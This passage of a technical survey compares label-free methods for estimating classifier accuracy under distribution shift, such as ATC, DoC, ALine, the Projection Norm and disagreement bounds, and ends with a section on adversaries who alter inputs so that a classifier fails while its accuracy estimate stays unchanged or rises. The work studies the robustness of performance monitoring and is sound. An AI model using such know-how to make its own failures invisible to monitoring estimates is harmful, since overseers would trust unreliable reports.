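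### Retraining on the classifier's own predictions

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, measure how much a model changes when it learns from its own answers on the target. The method applies to a classifier fine-tuned from a pretrained network with weights $\theta_0$, and has three steps:

1. Label the $m$ target inputs with the classifier's own predictions.
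2. Start again from $\theta_0$ and fine-tune on these inputs and labels, which gives weights $\tilde\theta$.
3. Fine-tune $\theta_0$ in the same way on $m$ labeled source examples, which gives reference weights $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and compute $\lVert\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\tilde\theta\rVert_2$.

A larger distance, called the Projection Norm, suggests a higher error. A linear model with two weights shows why. Suppose the true output is $3x_1+4x_2$, but $x_2$ is always 0 in the source data. Among models that fit this data, the one with the smallest weights is $3x_1$. Retraining on a target input labeled with this model's own output gives the smallest weights that reproduce that output.

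| Target input | Model's output | True output | Retrained weights | Projection Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (3, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 7 | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.1 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 11 | (0.6, 1.2) | 2.7 |

The model's output is 3 every time, so a method that uses only outputs can't distinguish the three cases. The retrained weights do change, because the target inputs vary in a direction that the source never covered. However, if the true output were $3x_1$, the model would be right on all three inputs and the distances would be the same. To bound the error, Yu and colleagues therefore need assumptions about the true model, one of which is that its projections onto the source inputs and the target inputs have the same length. On most corrupted CIFAR-10 datasets, the two lengths were within a factor of two of each other, but Yu and colleagues could check this only because they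 had the labels.

The table gives the average squared correlation between each statistic and the true error, across 90 corrupted versions of the CIFAR test sets and a collection of shifted sentence-pair datasets.

| Statistic | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation accuracy | 0.816 | 0.866 | not applicable |
| Agreement of two training runs | 0.734 | 0.928 | 0.409 |
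| Average confidence | 0.904 | 0.916 | 0.505 |
| ATC | 0.913 | 0.939 | 0.522 |
| Projection Norm | 0.935 | 0.972 | 0.603 |

Most of the advantage on CIFAR-100 came from datasets with high error, where average confidence and ATC often underestimated the error. But these correlations measure how well a line fits when the true errors are already known. They don't show how far off an estimate would be if a user fitted the line on blurred photographs and then applied it to, say, paintings.

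The Projection Norm's mistakes also differ from those of other methods. On CIFAR-100, Yu and colleagues fitted a line for each method and compared the residuals. The residuals of average confidence and ATC had a correlation of 0.98, so these two methods give nearly the same information. The Projection Norm's residuals had correlations between −0.19 and 0.05 with those of the other methods. Averaging the Projection Norm with ATC raised the squared correlation only from 0.978 to 0.982, though there was little room for improvement.

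Fine-tuning needs enough target inputs. The squared correlation on CIFAR-100 was 0.942 with 1,000 inputs but 0.466 with 100. The method also tends to overestimate error under label shift, because it responds to any difference between the datasets, including differences that make the task easier. The feature distance showed the same weakness on Caltech.

### Scores from features, predictions and gradients

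Several statistics require neither a second task nor retraining. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) uses how far apart the classes lie in the network's features. The paper argues that as this distance grows, an upper limit on the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve, falls. For example, if two equally common classes follow bell curves of the same width, the best possible classifier is wrong on 16% of inputs when their centers are two standard deviations apart and on 2.3% when they are four apart. A low limit on the Bayes error shows that some classifier could do well on these features, but not that the classifier under test does, so the link between class separation and its accuracy has to come from experiments.

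The nuclear norm, which the first section mentioned, summarizes the prediction matrix. The matrix has one row of probabilities per target input and one column per class, and the norm is the sum of its singular values, which measure its extent along independent directions. Dividing by the largest possible value gives a score of at most 1. Take two classes:

- If the classifier is certain every time and predicts each class equally often, the score is 1.
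- If it is certain every time but always predicts the same class, the score is 0.71.
- If it gives every input probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 0.5.

Deng and colleagues, in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, combine confidence with spread because each misses something the other captures. Average confidence would be 100% in both of the first two cases, although a classifier that always gives the same answer on a balanced target is right only half the time. The score assumes the target classes are reasonably balanced. At a hospital where 90% of patches contain tumor, a perfect and fully certain classifier scores only 0.89.

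Xie and colleagues' MaNo (2024) rescales the classifier's raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one for each input, then takes a norm of the resulting matrix that gives large entries extra weight. The rationale is that large raw scores indicate inputs far from the boundaries between classes, where mistakes should be rarer. Unlike the nuclear norm, this norm adds up the entries separately, so it doesn't penalize a classifier that predicts the same class for everything.

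Energy-based scores use $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, the negative of the energy, where the $z_j$ are the model's raw scores. Raw scores of 3 and 0 give a confidence of 0.95, as do 6 and 3, but the energy-based values are 3.05 and 6.05. Energy therefore reflects the overall size of the raw scores, which confidence discards. This may help to recognize unfamiliar inputs, but energy is not on a percentage scale. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tried energy in place of confidence on heart images with artificial shifts. With ATC's threshold, the estimates were off by 18.8 points on average, against 3.2 with maximum confidence. With the DoC correction, energy was slightly better, at 13.5 points against 14.4. These results are for energy as a score for individual predictions, so they don't rule out that regressing accuracy on a dataset's energy would work.

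Gradient-based scores are related to the Projection Norm but take less computation. These methods label the target inputs with the classifier's own predictions and compute how much a training step on these labels would change the last layer, without doing the training. For one input with two classes, the size of this change is proportional to $1-q$ times the length of the feature vector, where $q$ is the classifier's confidence. If the classifier is confident but wrong, the gradient is therefore close to zero and the estimated accuracy is too high.

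Li and colleagues, in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, criticize this whole family of methods for relying only on evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions become biased under shift. They add a foundation model as an outside reference. This helps if the foundation model handles the shift better than the classifier does, which is itself an assumption about the target data.

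### Whether a fitted line carries over

Garg and colleagues tested whether a line fitted on some shifts works on others. They used BREEDS, a set of four benchmarks that merges ImageNet classes into broader ones. The training data contain some subtypes of each broad class, and the target can contain others. A network might learn "dog" from one group of breeds and then be tested on different breeds.

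In one test, Guillory and colleagues' DoC regression was fitted to labeled photographs of the training subtypes under corruption and other shifts, then applied to photographs of new subtypes. On Living-17, which has 17 classes of living things, the fitted regression was off by 13.26 points on average, compared with 24.41 for DoC without fitting and 10.22 for ATC, which needed no labeled shifted data. Results are also reported for all four benchmarks, with slightly different values for Living-17.

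| Benchmark | DoC, no fitting (MAE, points) | DoC, fitted line (MAE, points) | ATC, no fitting (MAE, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 24.3 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| Nonliving-26 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| Entity-13 | 22.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Entity-30 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 |

Fitting removed between 39% and 61% of the error, so the known subtypes provided useful information about the new ones. But the relation between DoC and accuracy was different for the new subtypes, and the remaining error of 9 to 18 points is too large for most decisions. The evidence that ATC is better is also weaker than the Living-17 result suggests. ATC was slightly worse than the fitted line on Nonliving-26, and in the paper's main results, ATC with maximum confidence was off by 13.0 or 14.5 points on the new subtypes of Living-17, depending on the network, about the same as the fitted line.

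The test used a regression on DoC, so it gives only indirect evidence about feature distance and rotation accuracy. Garg and colleagues did find a similar gap between old and new subtypes in the linear fits of the other methods they compared. Altering photographs of known breeds also can't produce a new breed, so Deng and Zheng's method would have had no examples of this shift for learning the slope.

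## How the estimators compare on real-world shifts

Three papers compare several label-free estimators, and each introduces one of them. Garg and colleagues introduced ATC and found it the most accurate. Baek and colleagues introduced ALine, and its ALine-D version beat ATC on eight of ten shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg introduced DIS² and found that its lower bound stayed at or below the true accuracy far more often than the other methods' estimates did. These findings can all be true because the papers test different networks on different shifts and score the results differently.

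### What each comparison averages over

Garg and colleagues keep the network design fixed and vary the target data. For most image datasets, they trained a DenseNet121 four times with different random seeds and repeated the tests with a ResNet50. For two text datasets, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model. They average the MAE over target datasets and training runs, so it measures how well a method estimates the accuracy of one kind of network across different targets.

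For each shift, Baek and colleagues averaged each estimator's error over a pool of networks. The pools ranged from 36 networks for the RxRx1 cell images to 467 for CIFAR-10. This design favors ALine, which needs several networks, and disadvantages ATC, which they found generally inaccurate for networks that do poorly on the target. The pools contain many such networks. In the hospital data pool, 56 of the 269 networks are AlexNet or SqueezeNet, two old and weak designs, so ATC's average there partly reflects models that nobody would use today.

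Rosenfeld and Garg use eleven image datasets, with one network design for each, and train every network in five ways: ordinary training and four methods that adapt the network to unlabeled target inputs, two of them domain-adversarial. The paper lists 32 shifted targets, but the reported coverage figures are multiples of 1/90 and 1/60, which fits 30 targets combined with the three methods that are not domain-adversarial and the two that are.

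### Errors on shared benchmarks

The table gives MAE in percentage points. Both papers use ATC with the negative entropy score. The figures from Garg and colleagues are for DenseNet121 after temperature scaling. Their ImageNet row combines three versions of ImageNet-V2 with a set of hand-drawn sketches.

| Target | Study | ALine-D | ATC | DoC | Average confidence | Agreement of two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
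| fMoW (satellite images) | Baek and colleagues | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| fMoW | Garg and colleagues | – | 2.7 | 4.5 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | Baek and colleagues | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| RxRx1 | Garg and colleagues | – | 4.5 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Baek and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 66.2 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | Garg and colleagues | – | 0.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
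| Camelyon17 (hospital data) | Baek and colleagues | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | Baek and colleagues | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

No method is best on every shift. In Baek and colleagues' results, ATC is the best of the five methods on ImageNet-V2 and average confidence is the worst, while on iWildCam their ranks are reversed. On RxRx1, the two papers' results differ on whether ATC or DoC is better. The best method can also depend on the network. With a ResNet50 on RxRx1, Garg and colleagues found average confidence slightly better than ATC (an error of 5.2 points against 5.6).

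ALine-D has the lowest average error over Baek and colleagues' ten shifts, at 2.2 points against 3.9 for ATC. On the eight shifts where the agreements lie close to a line, the two methods are nearly tied, at 1.5 and 1.9. Most of ALine-D's advantage comes from the other two, the hospital and wildlife data, where it averages 5.2 points and ATC 12.0. The agreements on those two do not lie close to a line, so by this check users should not trust ALine there. Baek and colleagues call its advantage on these shifts surprising and leave the explanation to later work.

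ATC's advantage over earlier methods also varies widely between shifts. Garg and colleagues describe ATC as two to four times more accurate than those methods. On the natural ImageNet shifts, ATC with negative entropy had an error of 0.8 points, almost eight times smaller than the 6.2 points from the disagreement of two training runs. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, ATC's error was 4.9 points and the disagreement method's was 6.3.

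None of the three papers' main tables includes the simplest estimate, which is that accuracy has not changed. We can roughly estimate its error on fMoW because Baek and colleagues' accuracies lie almost exactly on a line, which implies a drop of at most about seven points at any source accuracy. Using the agreement of two networks as the estimate gave an error of 9.0 points, so it was worse than reporting the source accuracy unchanged. The paired networks in Baek and colleagues' pool can have different designs, whereas the theory behind the method concerns repeated runs of one training procedure, which Garg and colleagues used.

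### Why average confidence errs by 66 points in one paper and 6 in another

Differences between the shifts can't explain this gap. Garg and colleagues' natural shifts include sketches, which look less like ordinary photographs than ImageNet-V2 does, so their test should be harder.

Overconfidence in a different pool of networks can't explain the 66-point error either. If the 49 networks in Baek and colleagues' ImageNet pool averaged 78% accuracy on the source, a plausible figure for pretrained networks of that period, their accuracy line gives 66.3% on ImageNet-V2. Even a network that was 100% confident about every image would then overestimate its accuracy by only about 34 points. An error of 66 points would require an average confidence close to zero.

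The DoC figure supports this. If confidence is near zero on both datasets, DoC has no drop in confidence to subtract, so its estimate is the source accuracy. Its error is then the drop in accuracy, which is $78-66.3=11.7$ points in this example, close to the reported 11.5.

Baek and colleagues do not comment on average confidence's 66.2-point error in their discussion of the results. One possible cause is a processing mistake, such as applying the conversion from raw scores to probabilities twice. With 1,000 classes, this would cap every confidence at 0.27%. ATC would be affected much less, because it depends on the order of the scores and not on their level, and its error on the same data was 1.1 points. Whatever the cause, the figure is weak evidence about average confidence as a method, but it raises the method's average error over the ten shifts from 5.4 points to 11.4.

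Calibration explains differences within Garg and colleagues' results, where temperature scaling removed two thirds of the error of average confidence on the natural ImageNet shifts. Scaling can also go wrong. For fMoW with DenseNet121, the error after scaling averaged 12.8 points, with a standard deviation of 12.1 across the four training runs. With ResNet50 it averaged 5.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The DenseNet121 error before scaling was 33.5 points, so a complete failure of scaling in one run and normal results in the other three would produce similar figures. The 12.8 average is therefore probably a poor guide to the method's performance.

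### How the order depends on the measure

Rosenfeld and Garg report coverage, MAE, and the average error on the shifts where a method overestimated accuracy. All methods except DIS² use temperature scaling. The last two columns are for domain-adversarially trained networks.

| Method | MAE (points) | Coverage | Average overestimate, where accuracy was overestimated (points) | MAE, domain-adversarial | Coverage, domain-adversarial |
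|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 | 8.4 | 18.3% |
| COT | 6.9 | 25.6% | 8.5 | 8.1 | 18.3% |
| DIS², logits, no sampling margin | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 | 6.4 | 41.7% |
| DoC | 10.5 | 16.7% | 12.2 | 10.9 | 1.7% |
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 11.8 | 10.8 | 1.7% |
| DIS², logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 | 9.4 | 75.0% |

For networks that are not domain-adversarial, ATC has the lowest MAE and DIS² with its sampling margin has the highest. DIS² with the margin has the best coverage, while ATC avoids overestimating accuracy on only 30% of shifts, which is still more than COT, DoC or average confidence. For domain-adversarial networks, DIS² without the margin has the lowest MAE, but its coverage is only 41.7%.

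ATC also tends to overestimate accuracy. It did so on 70% of the shifts, by 8.4 points on average, and these overestimates account for 5.9 of its 6.7 points of MAE. On the other 30%, it underestimated accuracy by about 2.7 points on average. So if ATC predicts that a model will be 90% accurate at a hospital, the true figure is more likely to be below 90% than above it, assuming the hospital's shift resembles these.

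A user could correct for this by subtracting a constant from every ATC estimate. To test this, Rosenfeld and Garg took each dataset in turn, found the constant that gave a target coverage on the other datasets, and applied it to the one left out. With a 95% target, ATC reached 94.4% coverage with the same MAE as DIS², which is an exception to the statement in the paper's main text that the adjusted methods have higher MAE than DIS². With a 99% target, COT reached 95.6% coverage.

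Where the adjusted methods still overestimate accuracy, they do worse than DIS², with errors of almost 9 points for ATC and almost 5 for COT. The reported averages imply that ATC's constant correction was about 19 points, so even an estimate of 100% would become 81%. A hospital that requires 85% accuracy could therefore never use adjusted ATC to confirm that a model meets its requirement. DIS² can give an error bound low enough to do so, because the size of its bound depends on the shift.

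The 98.9% coverage of DIS² is less certain than it looks. It means that 89 of 90 bounds were valid, but the 90 tests aren't independent if they cover 30 shifts with three training methods each. Even 30 successes in 30 independent tests would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

The best method can also change when the goal is to rank models rather than estimate their accuracy. On RxRx1, agreement between two networks had the largest error in Baek and colleagues' results but ranked models almost perfectly in *ODP-Bench*. Baek and colleagues also compared ALine-D with the Projection Norm, whose score is not a percentage, on all the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. They tested one ResNet18 and used 29 other pretrained networks to fit the agreement line. The two methods performed similarly, with rank correlations with true accuracy of 0.995 for ALine-D and 0.98 for the Projection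 Norm, and squared correlations of 0.974 and 0.973.

### Choices that a user could not make

For ATC, DoC and average confidence, Baek and colleagues report the better of the results with and without temperature scaling, a choice that requires target labels. This favors ALine's competitors, so it doesn't inflate ALine's lead, but a user without labels may not get errors as low as those in the table.

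Which of ATC's two scores works better depends on the shift. After scaling, Garg and colleagues found that negative entropy had a lower error on natural ImageNet shifts (0.8 points, against 2.2 for maximum confidence), while maximum confidence had a lower error on corrupted photographs (2.5 points, against 4.9 for negative entropy). A user who doesn't know what kind of shift has occurred can't tell which score to use. For their importance weighting baseline, Garg and colleagues also tried several ways of dividing confidence into bins and kept the one that worked best.

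DIS² has a similar problem. Rosenfeld and Garg chose critics that use logits after seeing that these gave tighter bounds that still held, and they measured coverage on the same kinds of shifts, so it could be lower on a new collection of shifts. Both teams were more careful when choosing settings for the networks themselves. Garg and colleagues used standard published settings without further tuning, and Rosenfeld and Garg chose the settings for the adaptation methods by accuracy on held-out source data.

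### Mostly corrupted photographs

Outside the BREEDS datasets, Garg and colleagues tested their methods on 428 target datasets, 380 of which consist of artificially corrupted photographs. These 380 come from applying 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and pixelation, at five strengths to four sets of images. For ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the paper averages corrupted and natural shifts separately, so the corrupted datasets don't outweigh the natural ones. But the natural-shift average covers only one dataset for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

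Corruptions can be a hard test. After temperature scaling, every method in Garg and colleagues' comparison had a larger error on corrupted ImageNet photographs than on the natural shifts. But all 380 corrupted datasets reuse the original photographs and labels, so the class frequencies and the labeling rule never change. Corruptions therefore always satisfy the assumption of stable class frequencies made by methods such as COT, and good results on them don't show how well a method handles label shift or concept shift.

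Rosenfeld and Garg criticize evaluations that use only one type of shift, and only 7 of their 32 shifted targets are corruptions. Another 12 come from BREEDS, whose four datasets all draw on ImageNet, so ImageNet photographs still strongly influence the averages.

Yu and colleagues find in their survey that benchmarks for shifted data are similarly narrow in general. Images are the most common kind of real-world data, and the great majority of image benchmarks are for classification. Most image datasets contain only one kind of shift, such as a change of style, background or location. Yu and colleagues recommend datasets that record several attributes of each image, so that researchers can vary them separately or together. Researchers could then test how estimators perform when, for example, the background and the class frequencies change at once.

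### Few tests on text, tables and patients

Garg and colleagues' two text datasets gave very different results. When the task was to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews written by people who don't appear in the training data, ATC, DoC, average confidence and importance weighting were off by similar amounts, between 1.6 and 2.4 points. On the toxicity task described earlier, which has 18 targets defined by whether a comment mentions a particular identity, ATC was off by 7.1 points and the other three by about 11.

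Estimating accuracy from the disagreement between two training runs did badly on both, with errors of 17.9 and 16.7 points, probably because both runs start from the same pretrained DistilBERT and repeat many of its mistakes. That would fit the later finding that fine-tuned copies of one foundation model agree too often on target data.

None of the three papers includes tabular data, although many deployed classifiers use it and concept shift is common in such data. The comparisons by Kivimäki and colleagues are relevant to tabular data, but they simulate covariate shift.

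The only medical evidence in these comparisons comes from the tissue patches, which include just two shifted hospitals. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells after genetic treatments, not images of patients. Rosenfeld and Garg also use the tissue patches but report only averages over all eleven datasets, so we can't see how DIS² did on the patches alone.

The networks are also mostly old. Garg and colleagues and Rosenfeld and Garg use ResNets and DenseNets for nearly all their image tests. Baek and colleagues' ImageNet pool includes some vision transformers, the type of network behind many current image models, and their satellite pool includes two networks pretrained with CLIP. The 2026 comparison in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* is newer but has no clear winner either.

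Pretraining also makes the old benchmarks harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues warn that it can leak information about the test data into the model. Rosenfeld and Garg avoided this for BREEDS by training from scratch, because a network pretrained on ImageNet would already have seen the subtypes that are supposed to be new. If a model was pretrained on images from the web, a developer usually can't check whether they included a benchmark's target images, which have been public for years. If they did, the model's accuracy on the target images would overstate how well it handles shifted data, and an estimator that matched this accuracy might still fail on a new hospital's slides.

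## Failures under new subpopulations, spurious correlations and adversarial data

In Garg and colleagues' comparison, the estimators did worst on photographs of subtypes missing from the training data. This is a realistic problem for a hospital, because a classifier trained on common tumors will eventually receive a rare one.

### Subtypes missing from the training data

The BREEDS benchmarks allow a direct test of how new subpopulations affect the estimates. Garg and colleagues used two groups of target datasets, one with new photographs of the subtypes in the training data and one with photographs of subtypes that the network had never seen. Both groups contain recollected and artificially corrupted photographs, so they differ mainly in their subtypes. The table gives the average error in percentage points for a DenseNet121 after temperature scaling. ATC uses the negative entropy score.

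| Benchmark | ATC, known subtypes | ATC, new subtypes | Average confidence, known | Average confidence, new | Disagreement of two runs, known | Disagreement of two runs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 10.9 | 21.6 | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 14.3 | 26.3 | 12.9 | 23.2 |
| Living-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 9.9 | 23.5 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 16.1 | 29.9 | 16.6 | 29.6 |

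ATC remains the most accurate of the three methods everywhere, but new subtypes multiply its error by 1.4 to 2.7 and the errors of the other two by 1.8 to 2.5. On Nonliving-26, an ATC estimate of 60% would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 42%.

ATC's estimate is accurate only if the wrong predictions it counts as correct are balanced by correct predictions it counts as wrong, and a new subtype can upset that balance. Suppose a network that distinguishes dogs from wolves misclassifies 40 of 100 photographs of an unfamiliar, wolf-like breed of dog. If 20 of the 40 look just like the wolves in the training data, their scores will be above the threshold, and ATC will count them as correct. If only 5 of the correct predictions score below the threshold, ATC estimates 25 errors instead of 40.

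The table doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, but on the shifts that Rosenfeld and Garg tested, which include BREEDS, the overestimates grew as the true accuracy fell. An estimator that detects only part of each loss of accuracy would produce this pattern. For example, if it detects 60% of every loss, its estimate is 4 points too high after a 10-point loss and 20 points too high after a 50-point loss.

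The trained-critic bound did better on new subtypes, though it was not perfect. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant and colleagues report a classifier's true error and the bound on each of the four benchmarks. The true errors ranged from 46.5% to 69.5%. With Rosenfeld and Garg's loss for training the critic, the bound was above the true error on all four, by 2 to 16 points. With Marchant and colleagues' corrected loss, it was above the true error on three and 2.3 points below it on Entity-13. They computed each bound only once, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from individual source-target pairs.

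### A model with one true and one spurious feature

Garg and colleagues use a simple model to show when ATC handles a spurious correlation. Each input has two features. The true feature $v$ is positive for one class and negative for the other, and its absolute value is uniformly distributed between a minimum and a maximum. The spurious feature $s$ is either 1 or −1, and in the source data it usually has the same sign as $v$. In tissue patches, for example, $v$ might measure cell shape and $s$ might record which of two dyes a laboratory used, if most tumor patches came from one laboratory.

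Suppose the absolute value of $v$ lies between 0.1 and 1, and the classifier predicts the class from the sign of

$$v+0.5\,s.$$

Its confidence rises with the absolute value of this sum, which we can call the score.

Training can give $s$ some weight even though a classifier that used $v$ alone would never make a mistake. Garg and colleagues cite two reasons from earlier work by Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur. The first is that inputs on which the two features conflict are rare in the training data, and a small sample of them is unlikely to include the hardest cases. With five such examples, the smallest absolute value of $v$ averages 0.25, not 0.1, so a classifier trained to maximize the gap between the classes can use $s$ without losing training accuracy. The second is that stopping training after a limited number of steps also leaves some weight on $s$. The weight of 0.5 here is only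 meant to keep the arithmetic simple.

When the features agree, the score is between 0.6 and 1.5 and the prediction is always right. When they conflict, the prediction is wrong if $|v|$ is below 0.5, which happens for $0.4/0.9=44.4\%$ of conflicting inputs.

ATC places its threshold so that as many source inputs score below it as the classifier gets wrong, which here means 0.2. Conflicting inputs score below 0.2 when $|v|$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, which is again 44.4% of them, and no input with agreeing features scores below 0.6. This holds however common conflicting inputs are, so the threshold is 0.2 for any strength of the correlation.

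If the features agree on 90% of source inputs, the source error is 4.4%. In a target where they agree on 50%, the true error is $0.5\times0.444=22.2\%$, and ATC's estimate is also 22.2%. If they always conflict, the true error and the estimate are both 44.4%. Garg and colleagues prove that, given enough source data, ATC estimates the error correctly in this model for every classifier with a positive weight on the true feature. When the classifier relies on the spurious feature, as here, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how many conflicting examples the source data contain. With 10,000 source examples, 1,000 of them conflicting, they guarantee that the estimate is within about 7 points of the true error with 95% probability.

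ATC succeeds because the shift changes how many inputs conflict but not the conflicting inputs themselves. Suppose $|v|$ also shifts, so that it lies between 0.1 and 0.6 in the target, perhaps because a weaker stain makes all cell shapes harder to see. The classifier is then wrong on $0.4/0.5=80\%$ of conflicting inputs, so its error is 40%. ATC counts as errors only the 60% of conflicting inputs with $|v|$ between 0.3 and 0.6, so it estimates an error of 30%. It misses those with $|v|$ below 0.3, because the classifier follows $s$ on them with a score above 0.2.

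The table compares the other methods on the same model, giving the estimated error in each target. For average confidence and DoC, I fitted a temperature of about 0.18 on the source data. The critic columns give the bound for the best possible linear critic, without the margin for sampling error.

| Target data | True error (%) | ATC | Average confidence | DoC | Critic using the score | Critic using both features |
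|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features agree on 50% of inputs | 22.2 | 22.2 | 13 | 14 | 24.4 | 26.7 |
| Same, and a narrower range for $v$ | 40.0 | 30.0 | 16 | 17 | 25.0 | 40.0 |

Average confidence and DoC underestimate the error in both rows, and by more when the true error is larger, as Rosenfeld and Garg found on their benchmarks. In the top row, the critic that disagrees most with the classifier always follows the spurious feature. It disagrees on every conflicting input that the classifier gets right, which makes the bound slightly too high. In the bottom row, the best critic follows the true feature, and the bound equals the true error. A critic that receives only the score can't separate the two features, so its bound is 15 points too low.

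Comparing two training runs works badly in this model because both make nearly the same mistakes. A second classifier that gives $s$ a weight of 0.6 has an error of 27.8% in the top row but disagrees with the original on only 5.6% of inputs. In Garg and colleagues' simulation, importance weighting on confidence recovered the true accuracy with more than five bins of equal width, but not with 100 bins holding equal numbers of inputs.

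On the online comments, a real dataset where classifiers rely on a spurious correlation, ATC did better than the other confidence methods, as the model predicts, but its estimates were far from exact.

### When better source accuracy means worse target accuracy

In the two-feature model, relying less on the spurious feature improves accuracy on both source and target. If the features agree on 90% of source inputs and 50% of target inputs, any classifier of this form with a positive weight on the true feature and a nonnegative weight on the spurious one has exactly five times as much error on the target as on the source. Plotting target accuracy against source accuracy for many such classifiers gives an upward-sloping line, so source accuracy is a good way to tell which classifier is best on the target.

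The slope can reverse if the true feature is imperfect. Suppose the true feature indicates the right class for 80% of inputs in both source and target, the spurious feature does so for 90% in the source and 30% in the target, and their errors are independent within each class. Network A uses only the true feature, network B uses the spurious feature on a random half of the inputs and the true feature on the rest, and network C uses only the spurious feature.

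| Network | Source accuracy (%) | True target accuracy (%) | ALine-S estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, true feature | 80 | 80 | 51 |
| B, half and half | 85 | 55 | 64 |
| C, spurious feature | 90 | 30 | 77 |

A developer who chose the network with the best source accuracy would get the one that does worst on the target. ALine-S would lead to the same choice. A and C agree on 74% of source inputs and 38% of target inputs. A and B agree on 87% and 69%, as do B and C. The line through these agreements slopes upward, so ALine-S estimates higher target accuracy for a network with higher source accuracy.

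ALine's self-check would not reveal the problem. We can add two networks that use the spurious feature on a quarter and three quarters of the inputs, choosing the inputs so that each network's set includes the smaller sets. Across all ten pairs, agreement on the original data and agreement on the shifted data then have a squared correlation over 0.99 after the probit transform, well above Baek and colleagues' cutoff of 0.95. The developer can tell from the large drop in agreement that the networks now behave very differently, but not which of them is right.

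This is a constructed case, and Baek and colleagues found upward-sloping lines on most of their benchmarks, which suggests that such reversals are not the norm for ordinary collections of networks. However, those collections may contain few networks that avoid the spurious feature. If every network in a collection relies on it to a similar degree, the plot can't show what would happen to a network that doesn't.

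Errors in the source labels can also make source accuracy a poor guide to target accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) is about the pitfalls of noisy data for models used on a different distribution. For example, annotators might sometimes label by the spurious feature. Suppose the true feature is always right, the two features conflict on 20% of source inputs, and annotators follow the spurious one on three quarters of those. A network that classifies every input correctly then has a measured source accuracy of 85%, and one that follows only the spurious feature has 95%. On a target with correct labels where the features agree half the time, their accuracies are 100% and 50%. Every method that starts from labeled source data is affected by these errors. ATC, for example, would set its threshold for the perfect network as if 15% of the network's predictions were wrong.

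### Target data chosen by an adversary

The shifts so far arise without anyone trying to defeat the estimator, but an adversary, such as someone trying to get prohibited images past a content filter, can choose inputs to do so. Since unlabeled inputs do not determine accuracy, the adversary only needs to find inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the estimator cannot distinguish from ordinary ones.

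Suppose a classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 target patches and gives 100 of those 800 high confidence, half of them tumor and half normal. An adversary alters the 100 patches slightly so that the classifier assigns each the opposite class with the same confidence. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. But the classifier still outputs the same collection of probabilities, just for different patches, so average confidence, DoC, ATC and COT all return the same estimates as before.

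Agreement between networks doesn't change if the other networks make the same errors as the classifier on the altered patches. The trained critic detects the change only if it can disagree with the classifier on the altered patches while still agreeing with it on source data. If the altered patches have the same features as ordinary source patches of the wrong class, no critic that uses those features can do this, so the bound doesn't change.

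The adversary can also raise an accuracy estimate while lowering the true accuracy. In a test set of 1,000 examples, if the adversary turns 100 correct predictions with scores below ATC's threshold into mistakes with scores above it, accuracy falls by 10 points and ATC's estimate rises by 10.

Guillory and colleagues had already found that confidence-based estimates failed on photographs collected to fool ImageNet classifiers, even though the photographs were not chosen to fool the estimator.

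Rosenfeld and Garg's bound assumes that nobody chose the target data to make the classifier fail. Marchant and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption is false. They altered 0%, 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the images in each target dataset, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of its full range. They chose the changes to make the classifier wrong while the critic still agreed with it. This adversary is strong because it has access to the classifier, the true labels and the data used to train the critic. The critics used the classifier's raw scores.

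The table gives two of their targets, CIFAR-10.1 and the new subtypes of Entity-30. All entries are percentages.

| Target | Images altered | True error | Bound, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Bound, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0 | 9.3 | 19.4 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.5 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 28.5 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 25 | 21.9 | 18.7 | 24.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 35.7 | 20.2 | 28.5 |
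| Entity-30 | 0 | 64.8 | 71.5 | 71.8 |
| Entity-30 | 12.5 | 68.1 | 68.7 | 72.6 |
| Entity-30 | 25 | 72.4 | 64.8 | 70.2 |
| Entity-30 | 50 | 81.2 | 61.9 | 70.5 |

On CIFAR-10.1, the true error almost quadruples but the bounds barely change. On Entity-30, the bound with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss falls by almost 10 points as the error rises by 16 points, so a user watching only the bound would conclude that the classifier was improving.

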